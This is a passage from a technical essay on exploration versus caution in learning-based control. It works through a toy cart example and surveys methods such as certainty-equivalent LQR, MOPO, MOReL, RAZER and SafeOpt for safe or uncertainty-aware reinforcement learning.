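The push of 1 also has an even chance of reaching the wall, because the controller's best guess is that the cart will move exactly 1 metre, and it is as likely to go further as to stop short. The information objective does not account for this risk. The push would score the same if the wall were a person, and an equally informative push away from the wall would score no higher. OPAX's problem statement includes no safety constraints, and OPAX violates such constraints when researchers use it as a baseline for safer methods.

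Adding a large penalty for hitting the wall helps less than one might expect when planning is optimistic. With a push of 1, the cart could plausibly move anywhere from 0 to 2 metres, so H-UCRL can choose a hallucinated input that gives a movement of 0.5 metres, which almost eliminates the predicted penalty. The penalty deters an optimistic planner from a push only if it applies under every plausible model.

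Planning on the mean prediction, as *SOMBRL* does, can similarly miss a risk. For a push of 0.7, the mean model with its noise gives about a 0.1% chance of reaching the wall, but including uncertainty about b raises the chance to about 20%. The bonus then raises the push's score because of that same uncertainty.

Feldbaum's dual controller would weigh the collision correctly if its cost function included it. The controller averages over its whole belief distribution, so the expected cost of a push of 1 would include half the cost of a crash, and it would probe more gently or in the other direction. But this calculation becomes intractable with more than a few unknowns, and the approximations that made exploration practical dropped the part that would have accounted for the wall.

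## The case that ordinary control already explores enough

A machine produces data during normal operation. If those data already identify the dynamics, a deliberate experiment adds risk and provides little information that the controller wouldn't soon get without it.

Suppose the cart has to move 0.5 metres repeatedly, and someone puts it back after each move. A controller that acts as if b were exactly 1 pushes with 0.5, and the first move cuts the standard deviation of b from 0.5 to 0.19. OPAX would push with 1 instead. That push adds 100 to the precision of b, while an ordinary move adds 25, so the experiment gives as much information about b as four ordinary moves. But it also has an even chance of hitting the wall, and the cart would make those four moves anyway.

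PILCO, which Deisenroth and Rasmussen introduced in 2011, offers some support for this view. It learned to swing up and balance a pendulum on a real cart in a handful of trials, with 17.5 seconds of experience in total and no exploration bonus. It did start with random inputs, though, and its cost function levelled off far from the target. That shape encouraged some exploration, because while the pendulum was far from upright, a policy with an uncertain outcome scored better than one that was certain to fail.

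### A small model error costs only its square

Most of the theory behind this argument concerns the *linear-quadratic regulator* (LQR). The next state is a linear function of the state and the action, plus noise, and the cost is quadratic in both. To turn the cart into an LQR problem, give it the job of staying near a mark on the floor, well away from any wall. If x is its distance from the mark, then

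next x = a·x + b·u + w

and each step costs x² + u². On a flat floor, a is 1. In a shallow dip, a is below 1 because the cart rolls part of the way back by itself. A controller that knows a and b does best with a push proportional to the distance, u = −K·x, where

P = 1 + a²P / (1 + b²P) and K = abP / (1 + b²P)

The equation for P is a *Riccati equation*, and P measures the future cost of being away from the mark. With a = b = 1, P is 1.618 and K is 0.618. The controller cancels about 62% of the distance at each step, because cancelling all of it would take too much pushing.

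A certainty-equivalent controller puts its estimates of a and b into these formulas. Mania, Tu and Recht (2019) prove in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* that, once the model error is small enough, the extra cost is proportional to the square of that error. A model error of ε shifts K by an amount proportional to ε. But the cost is lowest at the best K, so its slope there is zero, and a small shift in K raises the cost roughly in proportion to the square of the shift.

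If the controller overestimates the flat-floor cart's b by 10%, K falls from 0.618 to 0.591 and the running cost rises by 0.14%. A 20% overestimate raises the cost by 0.54%, about four times as much, because the extra cost grows roughly with the square of the error. Estimation errors typically shrink like 1/√N with N measurements, so the extra cost shrinks like 1/N. Mania and colleagues prove the same square law for systems whose controller sees only noisy measurements of the state.

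A rough model is therefore enough for nearly optimal control of a linear system, so risky experiments can improve control only a little. *Statistical Learning Theory for Control*, a tutorial from 2022, adds that for almost every set of recorded data, no strategy improves on least-squares estimation plus certainty equivalence by more than a constant factor. This result concerns the best use of data that a controller already has, and ordinary operation doesn't always supply the right data.

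### Data that cannot contradict a wrong model

Control engineers call inputs *persistently exciting* if they keep varying enough to pin down every unknown parameter. For the regulator cart, with both a and b unknown, the test uses the averages of x², u² and xu over the recorded steps. The quantity

avg(x²)·avg(u²) − avg(xu)²

has to stay clear of zero. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Nonlinear Control*, use a version for nonlinear systems, which replaces x and u with the sensitivities of the predicted next state to each unknown parameter.

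The optimal LQR controller fails this test because its push is always the same multiple of x, so the quantity is exactly zero however much the noise shakes the cart.

This can go badly wrong. Suppose the controller's model has a = b = 1, and the controller commands a push of −0.618x. The model predicts that each step will leave 38.2% of the distance to the mark. But the drive belt has snapped, so b is 0, and the cart stands in a dip where a is 0.382. Each step does leave 38.2% of the distance, apart from noise. The motor spins without moving the cart, the running cost is 38% higher than with the motor off, and every measurement is consistent with the controller's model.

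This is *incomplete learning*, in which a controller settles on a wrong model that its own data never contradict. The controller with the snapped belt acts at every step, unlike one in the turn-off phenomenon, but it still can't learn that b is 0, because any pair of values with a − 0.618b = 0.382 fits its data equally well. In practice a controller keeps updating its estimates, so K varies slightly and provides some information, but the variation shrinks as the estimates settle.

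Adding a little random noise to the pushes fixes this. If the added noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the same as the cart's own noise, then after 25 steps the estimate of b has a standard deviation of about 0.2, which is small enough to tell a working motor from a snapped belt.

### Why the regret grows as √T

The added noise makes control slightly worse while it makes the model better, so there is a best amount of it. Mania and colleagues find it by balancing the two effects. Let v be the variance of the added noise, and ignore all constants. Over T steps, the noise costs about T·v. It also lets the controller estimate the direction that ordinary control hides, with a squared error of about 1/(T·v). By the square law, this is also the extra cost per step of acting on the estimate, which comes to 1/v over T steps. In total,

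regret ≈ T·v + 1/v

The regret is smallest when v = 1/√T, where it equals 2√T. For 10,000 steps, a variance of 0.01 gives a regret of 200, while a variance ten times larger or smaller gives 1,010. A controller that doesn't know T in advance can shrink the variance in proportion to 1/√t as time t passes.

An earlier analysis used a robust controller, designed to tolerate model error, whose guaranteed extra cost was proportional to the error rather than to its square. The same trade-off between exploration and model error then gave a regret of T^(2/3) instead of √T. Over a million steps, T^(2/3) is 10,000 and √T is 1,000.

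*Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR* (Simchowitz and Foster, 2020) proves that no algorithm can, in general, get regret down to something like log T, which researchers had hoped to do with more sophisticated exploration. A learner that stays close to the optimal controller can't distinguish the true system from nearby ones that call for a different controller. It has to deviate to tell them apart, and both the added regret and the information gained grow with the total squared deviation. A clever schedule of probes therefore involves roughly the same tradeoff as random noise.

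They also prove that the simple method achieves the optimal rate. Their algorithm starts from a known stabilising controller, re-estimates the model at intervals that double in length, and adds Gaussian noise to the certainty-equivalent action. With n state variables and m inputs, its regret grows as m·√(nT), which matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors and system-dependent constants. The first algorithm to reach √T regret for this problem was an optimistic algorithm that relied on an optimisation nobody knew how to solve efficiently.

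This weakens the case for elaborate exploration in linear systems, but it doesn't quite prove that ordinary control is enough, because adding noise is itself deliberate exploration, though of the crudest kind.

The results also barely cover the beginning of learning, when exploration is most dangerous, because they assume that somebody has supplied a stabilising controller. Mania and colleagues warn that certainty equivalence needs a much more accurate model than the robust method before the theory guarantees stability, and that robustness matters when uncertainty is moderate. For the flat-floor cart, the basic version of Simchowitz and Foster's theorem applies only once the errors in a and b are below 1/(54P⁵), or about 0.0017. The cart copes well with an error in b a hundred times larger, so the proof is very pessimistic, but the theorem still doesn't cover a controller that has only just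 started learning. The quadratic cost also has no extra penalty for a collision. Gaussian noise occasionally produces a large push, and if one drove the cart into a nearby wall, the regret formula would count only the squared distance.

### Nonlinear systems and sparse rewards

A linear system responds in the same way everywhere, so small perturbations around one state reveal how it would respond to a large push. In a nonlinear system, they may reveal only the local dynamics, as in the twelve-parameter example of Wagenmaker and colleagues.

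Nonlinearity alone doesn't make random exploration useless. Wagenmaker and colleagues also simulated a simplified drone, which is linear apart from gravity, and a nonlinear car. On both, exploration directed at the task needed about half as much data as random or uniform exploration. For the drone, it brought the excess cost down to 10 in fewer than 20 episodes, while the other methods took more than 40. Halving the data is useful, but it might not justify a much more dangerous experiment. The linear result no longer holds when crucial information is available only in states that random noise won't reach.

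One defence of ordinary control is that a controller doesn't need to know about states it never visits. Model-reference adaptive control, a classical technique that makes a machine follow the behaviour of a chosen reference model, works on this principle. It can track the reference model well even if its parameter estimates don't converge to the true values, which they do only if the task is rich enough to require it. The defence is convincing unless the best policy passes through states the current one doesn't visit, as in MountainCar.

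Sparse rewards cause the same failure even in a linear system. In LQR, the penalty rises with distance from the mark in every direction, and noise keeps knocking the cart away, so there is always an error to correct. Suppose instead that the original cart earns 1 point for stopping within 2 centimetres of a line 0.8 metres away, and loses 0.1 points whenever it uses its motor. The largest push is 1. If the true b is 1, a push of 0.8 succeeds about 16% of the time, so it earns about 0.16 points on average, more than the 0.1 it loses. But if the controller's estimate of b is 0.5, its model predicts that even the largest push will move the cart only 0.5 metres. The controller therefore leaves the motor off and never collects the data that would correct the estimate.

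As with the pendulum, averaging over the uncertainty doesn't help the controller. With the usual prior for b, the best push has only about a 4% chance of success, so the controller again stays put.

### Safety constraints that force informative actions

Two papers by Schiffer and Janson show that safety constraints can lead to exploration, even though they rule out some experiments. *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Schiffer and Janson, 2024) studies the one-dimensional problem of the regulator cart, with a and b unknown, and adds a safe region. The *expected* next position, a·x + b·u, must stay inside this region at every step.

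Suppose the flat-floor cart must now keep its expected position within 5 centimetres of the mark. When the cart is 20 centimetres away, the usual push of −0.124 would leave it at an expected 7.6 centimetres, so the controller has to push with −0.15. It makes such a correction whenever the cart is more than about 13 centimetres from the mark. The push is then no longer a fixed multiple of the distance, so the controller can use the data to estimate a and b separately. Schiffer and Janson call this "free exploration", because the controller has to make the correction anyway.

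This works only if the noise is large enough to keep pushing the system against its limits. Schiffer and Janson (2025) address the remaining cases in a second paper with the same main title. Their algorithm first explores for about √T steps, using a known safe controller plus a small push whose direction is chosen by a coin flip. It then compares the size of the noise with the size of the safe region.

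- If the noise is large, the constraint corrects the controller on a fixed fraction of steps. The model error then shrinks like 1/√t without any added noise, and the regret grows as √T.
- If the noise is small, the constraint hardly ever matters, and the algorithm uses the ordinary LQR controller with occasional corrections. A correction happens with probability of about T^(−1/4) and costs about T^(−1/4), so over T steps the corrections cost about √T.

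Earlier work had achieved only T^(2/3) regret, measured against the best safe controller of the form u = −K·x. That is a weak standard because, if the noise is unbounded, the only such controller that is always safe cancels the whole distance at every step. Schiffer and Janson instead compare their algorithm with the best controller that pushes in proportion to distance but corrects itself at the boundary.

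The guarantee depends on a lot of prior knowledge. An engineer has to supply a range that contains the true a and b, and an initial controller that keeps the system inside the region with room to spare. The constraint also applies only to the expected position. With the cart's noise of 10 centimetres, the actual position would often be more than 5 centimetres from the mark. If the noise has a known maximum, engineers can shrink the region by that amount to get a hard limit on the actual position.

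Both papers cover only one state variable and one input. *Rate-Optimal Regret for the Safe Learning-based Control of the Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2026) also achieves √T regret, using chance constraints that limit the probability of a violation at each time step. Safety constraints therefore need not worsen the long-run rate of learning in linear systems, at least when a safe starting point is available.

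### When ordinary operation is enough

A controller can sometimes do without added noise. Wang and colleagues prove that if the optimal policy is persistently exciting, regret over T episodes grows only like a power of log T, even for nonlinear systems that depend nonlinearly on their unknown parameters. Policies close to the optimal one are then informative too, so the controller can act on its best estimate and keep updating it. The squared model error after t episodes is roughly 1/t, which adds up to about log T over T episodes. If the optimal policy is not exciting, they prove a regret that grows with the square root of T.

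A linear system meets the condition if the engineer already knows how inputs affect it, or if the engineer knows how it moves without input and the optimal controller uses every input. The flat-floor cart is an example of the second case, as long as the controller knows that a is 1. The noise keeps displacing the cart and the controller keeps pushing it back, which adds an average of about 0.45 to the precision of b at each step. After 100 steps of ordinary operation, the standard deviation of b has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.14 without any experimental pushes.

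The proof still requires an initial exploratory policy whose data can identify the parameters. Wang and colleagues note that bounded random inputs are enough for a broad class of smooth nonlinear systems, although the constant in the guarantee may be very large. With a large constant, the guarantee may not rule out the difficulty that Wagenmaker's team found.

The case against deliberate exploration is strongest for a machine that already runs stably, stays close to one operating point, and has an objective that always shows which way to improve. A room's heating system is a good example. Such a machine needs at most a little input noise, which can fade over time. The case for deliberate exploration is much stronger when the reward is sparse, when a better policy depends on states the current one never reaches, or when the machine will later face tasks that its present work doesn't prepare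 it for.

A controller can partly check which situation it is in by calculating how informative its planned actions will be. The safe-learning method from Vignola's team uses this idea and forces exploration only when the greedy policy would be uninformative. The check covers only the unknowns in the model. If the engineer left the drive belt out of the model and fixed b at 1, the check would show nothing left to explore.

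## The case for staying where the model is reliable

A controller can also respond to reducible uncertainty by planning only in regions covered by its model's training data. One argument for this is that a planner tends to choose plans whose value its model overestimates. Another is that an unfamiliar region may contain states from which the machine cannot recover.

### How planning magnifies model errors

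Model exploitation doesn't require a particularly bad model. Suppose a controller compares 100 plans that would all do equally well on the real machine, and the model's prediction for each has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The plan that looks best will, on average, look about 2.5 points better than it is. With 10,000 plans, the figure is about 3.9 points. A more thorough search therefore makes the overestimate larger, even though the model's average error hasn't changed. In a learned model, the largest errors usually lie far from the data, so the search tends to pick plans that take the machine into unfamiliar conditions.

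Frauenknecht and colleagues express the problem as a gap C between promise and performance:

true return ≥ predicted return − C

An optimistic explorer such as H-UCRL can tolerate a large C early on, because whenever an outcome is worse than predicted, the new data correct the model. This reasoning doesn't apply to *offline* reinforcement learning, where a controller learns from a fixed set of recordings and can't collect more. Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, describe healthcare and industrial automation as natural settings for offline learning, because an expert has to oversee any exploratory action.

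The defence also fails when a mistake cannot be undone. Klenske and Hennig point out that most simple exploration methods suit tasks that restart repeatedly. In a single, ongoing run, nobody resets the controller to a familiar state after a bad experiment.

### Planning against the worst plausible model

The most direct form of caution is to judge every policy by its worst case. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, write the objective as

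maximum over policies of [minimum over plausible models of the expected return]

After a first push of 0.5, the plausible range for b is 0.63 to 1.37. The cart is now back at 1 metre from the wall and 0.8 metres from the target. Ignoring noise, the best-guess push of 0.8 would move the cart 1.10 metres if b were 1.37, so it would hit the wall. If a collision is worse than any miss, the worst-case planner pushes with just under 0.73. This keeps the cart clear of the wall for every plausible b, but if b is 0.63, the cart stops 34 centimetres short of the target.

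Before that first push, the plausible range for b was 0 to 2. Since b might have been 0, the worst-case miss was 0.8 metres whatever the controller did, and leaving the motor off was as good as any other safe choice. Worst-case planning therefore gives no reason to run the motor until data have already ruled out b = 0.

Searching for the worst plausible function is also expensive, so most practical methods use cheaper substitutes.

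### Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, train an ordinary policy inside the learned model but change the reward to

r − λ·u

where u is an upper bound on the model's error for that state and action. They show that a policy's total penalised reward in the model can't exceed its true return, if λ is large enough.

The proof bounds the error one step at a time. When the model predicts the wrong next state, the predicted return is off by the difference in value between that state and the real one. The total error is the sum of these differences along the simulated path, discounted by a factor ρ, slightly below 1, so that a reward t steps ahead counts ρᵗ times as much. Each difference is at most c·u, where c reflects how much future reward is at stake. Subtracting the largest possible error at each step, λ·u with λ = ρ·c, therefore gives a lower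 bound on the true return.

This is the *SOMBRL* objective with the sign reversed, since that method adds the same kind of term to get an upper bound.

The argument also limits how much the penalty can reduce the true return. The policy that does best under the penalty has a true return at least as high as any other policy's true return minus 2λ times the total uncertainty along that other policy's simulated path. It therefore does nearly as well as, or better than, any policy that stays where the model's uncertainty is low, but the guarantee is weak for policies that don't.

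The theoretical value of λ is very large, so practitioners tune λ instead. For example, if rewards lie between −1 and 1 and ρ is 0.99, then λ is 99, and an action with an error bound of only 0.01 receives a penalty of 0.99, almost the maximum reward for a step.

They also have to estimate u, because nobody knows the model's true error. According to *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024), Yu's team tried only the variance that the networks output, and later researchers introduced measures based on ensembles. The output variance represents noise, so a penalty on it would keep the cart off the gravel no matter how well the controller had learned how gravel behaves.

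Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Offline Robotic World Model*, used ensemble disagreement as the penalty for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. They trained policies in a model learned from recorded walking and evaluated them on the true dynamics. With the penalty weight λ at 0.5 or below, the policies earned high rewards in the model but collided with things or couldn't walk when evaluated. The robot walked well at λ = 1 and mostly stood still at λ = 2 or above. The team also trained a policy entirely on data recorded from the physical robot, with no physics simulator, and ran it on the hardware.

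Choosing λ is a weakness of this approach. The policies with the smallest penalties looked good in the model, so anyone choosing λ from the model's predictions would have picked policies that failed. Li's team could find the right λ by testing the policies, but an operator who turned to offline learning to avoid risky trials may not be able to do that.

With offline learning, whoever collected the data had to handle safety. The robot followed randomly drawn speed commands inside a rectangular boundary. If a command's predicted end point lay outside the boundary, the system drew another, and after several failures it sent the robot back towards the centre.

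### Cutting off simulated runs

A simulated run through the model is called a *rollout*. A method can end the rollout when uncertainty gets too high, instead of penalizing the uncertainty. MOReL classifies every state-action pair as known or unknown. Any unknown pair sends the simulation to an artificial state called HALT, where it stays forever and receives a large negative reward.

Yu and colleagues argue for their softer penalty on the grounds that it lets a policy take a few risky actions and then return to familiar ground, whereas HALT is permanent. The hard threshold does make it easy to see what caution costs. Suppose the best policy first enters unknown territory at time T. Even with unlimited data on the known region, Kidambi and colleagues' guarantee allows a loss of up to

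(2·R / (1 − ρ)) × average of ρᵀ

where R is the largest possible reward per step. With R = 1 and ρ = 0.99, this is 200 points if the best policy leaves the known region immediately, which is the entire range of possible returns. If it leaves after 500 steps, the loss is at most 1.3 points.

The reward assigned after a rollout is cut short also matters. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that ending rollouts in uncertain regions, with zero reward from then on, is equivalent to a version of MOReL's construction. Zero reward penalizes the controller only if it would otherwise have earned a positive total. If every step is given a negative reward for using fuel, a policy could score higher by entering uncertain regions, where the negative rewards stop.

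Other methods cut the rollout short but keep an estimate of the reward that would have followed. This estimate can be badly inflated, so a stricter cut-off isn't always safer. Ni and colleagues cut rollouts this way, without any penalty. With the cut-off at the highest uncertainty found in the recorded data, the average score on 12 simulated locomotion datasets was 80.1. With a stricter cut-off, at the 90th percentile, it fell to 22.5, because shorter rollouts depend more on the inflated estimates.

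The bound on C from Frauenknecht's team grows with the length of the rollout and with the worst model error in the region where the planner uses the model. Short rollouts keep C small but make the controller short-sighted, so the team's framework restricts the region instead, ending a rollout when the reducible uncertainty reaches a threshold κ₁. Small errors can still build up over many familiar steps, so a second threshold, κ₂, limits the total information lost during the rollout.

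A mechanism called Infoprop keeps that tally. In the earlier example of five networks, the predicted movements averaged 0.8 metres, with a variance of 0.01 from noise and 0.04 from disagreement. A standard rollout draws from a randomly chosen network, so it includes both, and the cart looks much noisier than it is. Infoprop treats the five predictions as imperfect measurements of one true distribution, which it estimates to have mean 0.8 and variance 0.01. It then calculates

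K = 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.04) = 0.2

and pulls each draw towards the mean. A draw of 1.1 becomes 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.86, with a leftover variance of (1 − 0.2) × 0.01 = 0.008. Over many draws, the simulated movements have a total variance of 0.01, which is the noise alone. The leftover variance measures how poorly the draw identifies what the real cart would have done. It's zero when the networks agree and approaches the full 0.01 when they disagree wildly. Infoprop adds up the corresponding entropy along the rollout and stops when the total passes κ₂.

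In the unicycle-robot experiment described in *Learning to Race in Minutes* (Subhasish, Hose and Trimpe, 2026), a person drove the robot round the track by joystick for the first minute, while an existing predictive controller kept it upright. After that, the robot alternated between running its latest policy and retraining it in the model. It completed its first lap after six minutes of real experience and reached its best performance after 11. Its average speed was then 0.5 metres per second, against 0.15 for the joystick-driven controller, and its top speed was 0.97, against 0.33. It had learned to take fast corners in a controlled slide, which is hard to capture in a conventional simulator.

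This robot learned something new despite avoiding uncertain regions, because only the simulated rollouts ended at the thresholds. The real robot ran each new policy on the track, and the resulting data enlarged the region where the model was reliable.

The experiment was a single training run on one track, and it included no run without the thresholds for comparison, so it doesn't show how much the caution contributed. The rival controller wasn't designed for racing. The robot could also tolerate crashes, since *The Mini Wheelbot* (2025), which introduced it, describes automatic resets. For settings where crashes matter more, Frauenknecht's team reports that a safety filter trained in the same kind of model reduced failures by two orders of magnitude compared with constrained-MDP methods, though without rigorous guarantees.

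### Optimism about ignorance, pessimism about noise

All these methods treat ignorance as something to avoid. Vlastelica, Blaes and colleagues (2023), in *Mind the Uncertainty*, avoid the noise and seek out the ignorance. Their planner, RAZER, minimises

expected task cost + w₁·(noise) − w₂·(ignorance) + safety cost

summed over the planning horizon. The noise term is the standard deviation that the networks predict, and the ignorance term is based on their disagreement. The safety cost is a large fixed charge for each step at which the predicted chance of breaking a constraint exceeds a limit δ. This chance includes both kinds of uncertainty, since a collision does the same damage whatever caused it.

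A visit can reduce ignorance but not noise, so the controller may as well keep out of noisy regions.

The main test was a toy maze in which an agent had to cross lava by one of three bridges. The longest route had walls, a shorter one had none, and the shortest was exposed to random gusts of wind. PETS, which averages over both kinds of uncertainty, found the unwalled route and stopped exploring. RAZER covered much more of the maze because it adds a bonus for reducible uncertainty. The researchers then gave both planners the same well-trained model. PETS sometimes took the windy bridge and reached the goal in 58% of its runs, while RAZER's success rate rose as high as 96% as they increased its noise penalty. When the penalty was too large, the agent barely moved.

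In another test, a robot arm had to carry a box through an area where its grip was unreliable. With the noise penalty, the arm slid the box along the table and lifted it only after leaving that area. It dropped the box less than 20% of the time, even with considerable noise.

The evidence for combining the two attitudes is weaker than this list suggests. In two of the four test environments, including the one with the arm, the planner used the true simulator instead of a learned model, so it had no ignorance to reduce. All the tests were in simulation. The maze does show that the order matters, because a noise penalty is useful only once the model has enough data to predict where the noise is, and the ignorance bonus led the planner to collect that data.

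For the cart, the bonus alone would favour the hardest push available, as OPAX does. With δ at 1%, the safety cost limits a forward push to about 0.44, which still cuts the standard deviation of b from 0.5 to 0.21. This limit works as intended only if the predicted 1% is accurate.

### Caution can preserve ignorance

The main objection to avoiding actions the model is uncertain about is that the controller never collects the data that would reduce the uncertainty. Ni and colleagues show this with two slot machines. All the recorded data come from machine A, which pays out half the time, and none come from machine B. An ensemble trained on these data is about ten times more uncertain about B than about A, so a controller with a large enough uncertainty penalty plays A forever, however well B pays.

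Their alternative maximises the average return over the plausible models, using a policy that remembers what has happened so far. It tries B for a while and then settles on the better machine. Suppose there are 100 plays and A pays out half the time. If B pays out 90% of the time, staying with A loses 40 payouts on average. Trying B ten times loses only 4 on average if B pays out 10% of the time.

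The results on realistic tasks were mixed. Ni's team tested their method, NEUBAY, on 33 recorded datasets. It achieved the best average score on 7, and 3 of those gains were statistically significant. But it averaged less than the best cautious method in each of the four groups of tasks, narrowly in one locomotion group (80.1 against 83.6) and widely in maze navigation (28.8 against 64.9). It did relatively well on poor-quality data, where the recorded behaviour leaves the most room for improvement, and badly where the data covered only a narrow range of situations.

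Adding a strong penalty to NEUBAY lowered the first locomotion average from 80.1 to 57.4, while a small one made almost no difference. On one dataset, however, a penalty nearly doubled the score, from 54.2 to 105.8, so caution can help as well as hurt. The researchers tuned their settings by testing policies in the true environment, as is common in this field, so an operator who cannot do this should expect lower scores than these.

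The turn-off phenomenon is an older form of the same objection, and a short calculation shows where the cautious push behind it comes from. Let e be the distance left to the target, b̂ the current estimate of b, and σ_b its standard deviation. With the cart's usual noise, the expected squared miss after a push of u is

(e − b̂·u)² + σ_b²·u² + 0.01

The first term is the miss that the controller expects, and the second is the risk from not knowing b, which grows with the push. Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives the earlier formula in this notation:

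u = b̂·e / (b̂² + σ_b²)

Suppose b̂ is 0.1, σ_b is 1 and the target is 0.5 metres away. A certainty-equivalent controller would push with 0.5/0.1 = 5, and the cart could end up 5 metres off in either direction, so some caution is sensible. But the cautious push is only 0.05, which raises the precision of b from 1 to about 1.25 and so lowers σ_b only to 0.90. A push of 0.5 would have lowered it to 0.20.

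The controller may not stay stuck. If the estimate and the distance stayed the same, each push would be a little stronger than the last, and σ_b would fall to about 0.26 after six pushes. With an estimate of 0.01 instead of 0.1, σ_b would take about 200 pushes to fall even to 0.71.

This problem comes from ignoring future measurements, which a pessimistic controller doesn't have to do. *On Minimax Optimal Dual Control for Fully Actuated Systems* lets an imaginary opponent choose both the disturbances and the unknown parameters to make the outcome as bad as possible. The best response still explores, because it accounts for the controller's ability to use later measurements. The methods that penalise or cut off rollouts instead treat the current uncertainty as permanent.

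### When lasting caution is correct

Sometimes the uncertainty is permanent. An offline policy that nobody will retrain, and that can't adapt while it runs, is always in the position of a dual controller on its last step, where the cautious action is optimal. Such a policy should avoid regions where the model is uncertain, and the designer only has to decide how strongly.

The other case is a failure that nobody can undo. Suppose a machine earns 1 point per episode, and an experiment has a 50% chance of revealing a way to earn 1.1 and a 10% chance of breaking the machine. If a repair subtracts 50 points, the expected loss is 5 points and the expected gain is about 0.05 points per episode, so the experiment is worth running if the machine has more than about 100 episodes left.

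If the machine can't be repaired, breaking it loses all of its future earnings. The expected loss is then 0.1 points for every remaining episode, against a gain of at most 0.05. A longer future increases the loss as fast as the gain, so the usual argument for exploring early, that there is plenty of time to benefit, doesn't apply. The controller should never run this experiment, even though its uncertainty will then be permanent.

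Ni and colleagues make a similar concession when they suggest that uncertainty penalties can be reintroduced in safety-critical domains. But safety only justifies avoiding experiments that might do irreparable damage. The controller can learn just as much from pushing the cart away from the wall as toward it, and a penalty on all uncertainty would discourage both. Methods for safe exploration therefore apply pessimism only to the safety constraints and let the controller seek information within them.

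## The case for exploring only with policies certified as safe

A controller can be pessimistic about safety and still look for information. It first finds the policies that would respect the safety constraints under every plausible model, which form its *safe set*. It then explores by running the policy in this set that should reveal the most about the dynamics. The new data rule out some of the plausible models, so more policies qualify for the safe set next time.

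OPAX's information objective could not rule out a crash, and a penalty on all uncertainty kept the controller from learning. A controller that explores only with a set of policies certified as safe can learn enough to add more policies to that set. It needs at least one safe policy to start, because it cannot run anything if the set is empty.

### How the cart's safe set grows

The cart again stands 1 metre from the wall, and someone puts it back after each push. Suppose the controller certifies a push only if the cart would stop short of the wall with b two standard deviations above its estimate and the noise two standard deviations towards the wall. If the estimate of b stays at 1, with standard deviation σ_b, a push of u has to satisfy

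(1 + 2σ_b)·u + 0.2 ≤ 1

so the largest certified push is 0.8/(1 + 2σ_b). Before any data, σ_b is 0.5 and the limit is 0.40. A push of 0.40 raises the precision of b from 4 to 20, which lowers σ_b to 0.22 and raises the limit to 0.55. If the controller always uses the hardest certified push, it goes on like this:

| Push number | Std. dev. of b beforehand | Largest certified push | Chance of reaching the wall |
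|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.4% |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.55 | 0.2% |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.62 | 0.2% |
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.66 | 0.3% |
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.68 | 0.3% |

The first four pushes raise the precision of b to 133, with a combined risk of about 1% of hitting the wall. OPAX's single push of 1 would raise it to 104, with a 50% risk. The cautious route therefore takes three more pushes but avoids nearly all the risk.

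The limit approaches 0.80 slowly, taking 19 pushes to reach 0.75. The last 20 centimetres are the allowance for noise, so the controller would need this margin even with an exact value of b. In a real run, the estimate of b would also change. If the true b were 1.25, the limit would settle near 0.64.

The controller can do better if the floor behind the cart is clear and the cart responds the same way in both directions. A push of −1 is then safe from the start. That single push raises the forward limit to 0.67, slightly higher than the limit after three forward pushes.

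A controller that only maximises reward inside its safe set may enlarge the set much more slowly than one that always uses the hardest certified push. Say the cart earns 1 point for stopping 0.2 metres away and 5 points for stopping 0.7 metres away. The greedy controller can't certify a push of 0.7 at first, so it keeps pushing with 0.2, and it needs 48 such pushes before it can certify 0.7. The other controller needs 6. *ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) makes the same criticism of optimism and Thompson sampling. Both methods explore in search of reward, but the best policy may lie outside the initial safe set, and neither method can try it until the set has grown.

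### From SafeOpt to learned dynamics

The best-known early algorithm of this kind is SafeOpt, which Sui, Gotovos and colleagues introduced in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2015). SafeOpt treats each trial as a black box and doesn't learn a dynamics model. It chooses settings, runs the trial, and measures performance and the remaining safety margin. Gaussian processes then predict both for untried settings.

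Baumann, Marco and colleagues (2021), in *GoSafe*, describe how the safe set expands. Leaving out an extension of their own, a new setting a′ joins the set if some certified setting a satisfies

l(a) − L·|a − a′| ≥ 0

where l(a) is the lower confidence bound on the margin at a, and L is the fastest rate at which the margin can change. For the cart, the margin is the distance left to the wall. If b is at most 2, each extra 0.1 of push can use up at most 0.2 metres. So if the controller is confident that a push of 0.4 leaves at least 0.5 metres, it can certify any push up to 0.65, ignoring noise.

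SafeOpt tracks two kinds of certified setting. Potential *maximisers* might be the best setting in the safe set. Trying a potential *expander* would certify at least one new setting if its measured margin were as high as the error bars allow. The algorithm chooses from both kinds, dividing its trials between improving performance and enlarging the safe set.

Sui's team proved that SafeOpt converges to the best setting it can reach safely, and tested it on movie recommendation and therapeutic spinal cord stimulation. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, used the approach to tune the controllers of small four-rotor aircraft. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018) split the process into two stages, enlarging the safe set and then optimising within it.

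These methods work well when a controller has only a few numbers to tune, such as the three gains of a standard industrial PID controller. As and colleagues argue that they don't scale much further, because the algorithm has to maintain the safe set explicitly over all possible settings.

SafeOpt also assumes that one trial doesn't affect the next. As and colleagues recount that Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause extended the idea in 2016 to decision processes with a finite number of states, where each action leads to another state. A rover on a grid of terrain could use such a method to infer which squares are safe from measurements on nearby ones. Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli write in *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (2025) that work in this line relies on known dynamics or direct measurements of safety. The rover's uncertainty would then concern the terrain rather than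 its own motion.

In 2017, Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues applied the idea to learned dynamics and defined safety as stability. They used *Lyapunov functions*, which are similar to a measure of energy. If the function's value decreases at every step, the system settles down instead of diverging.

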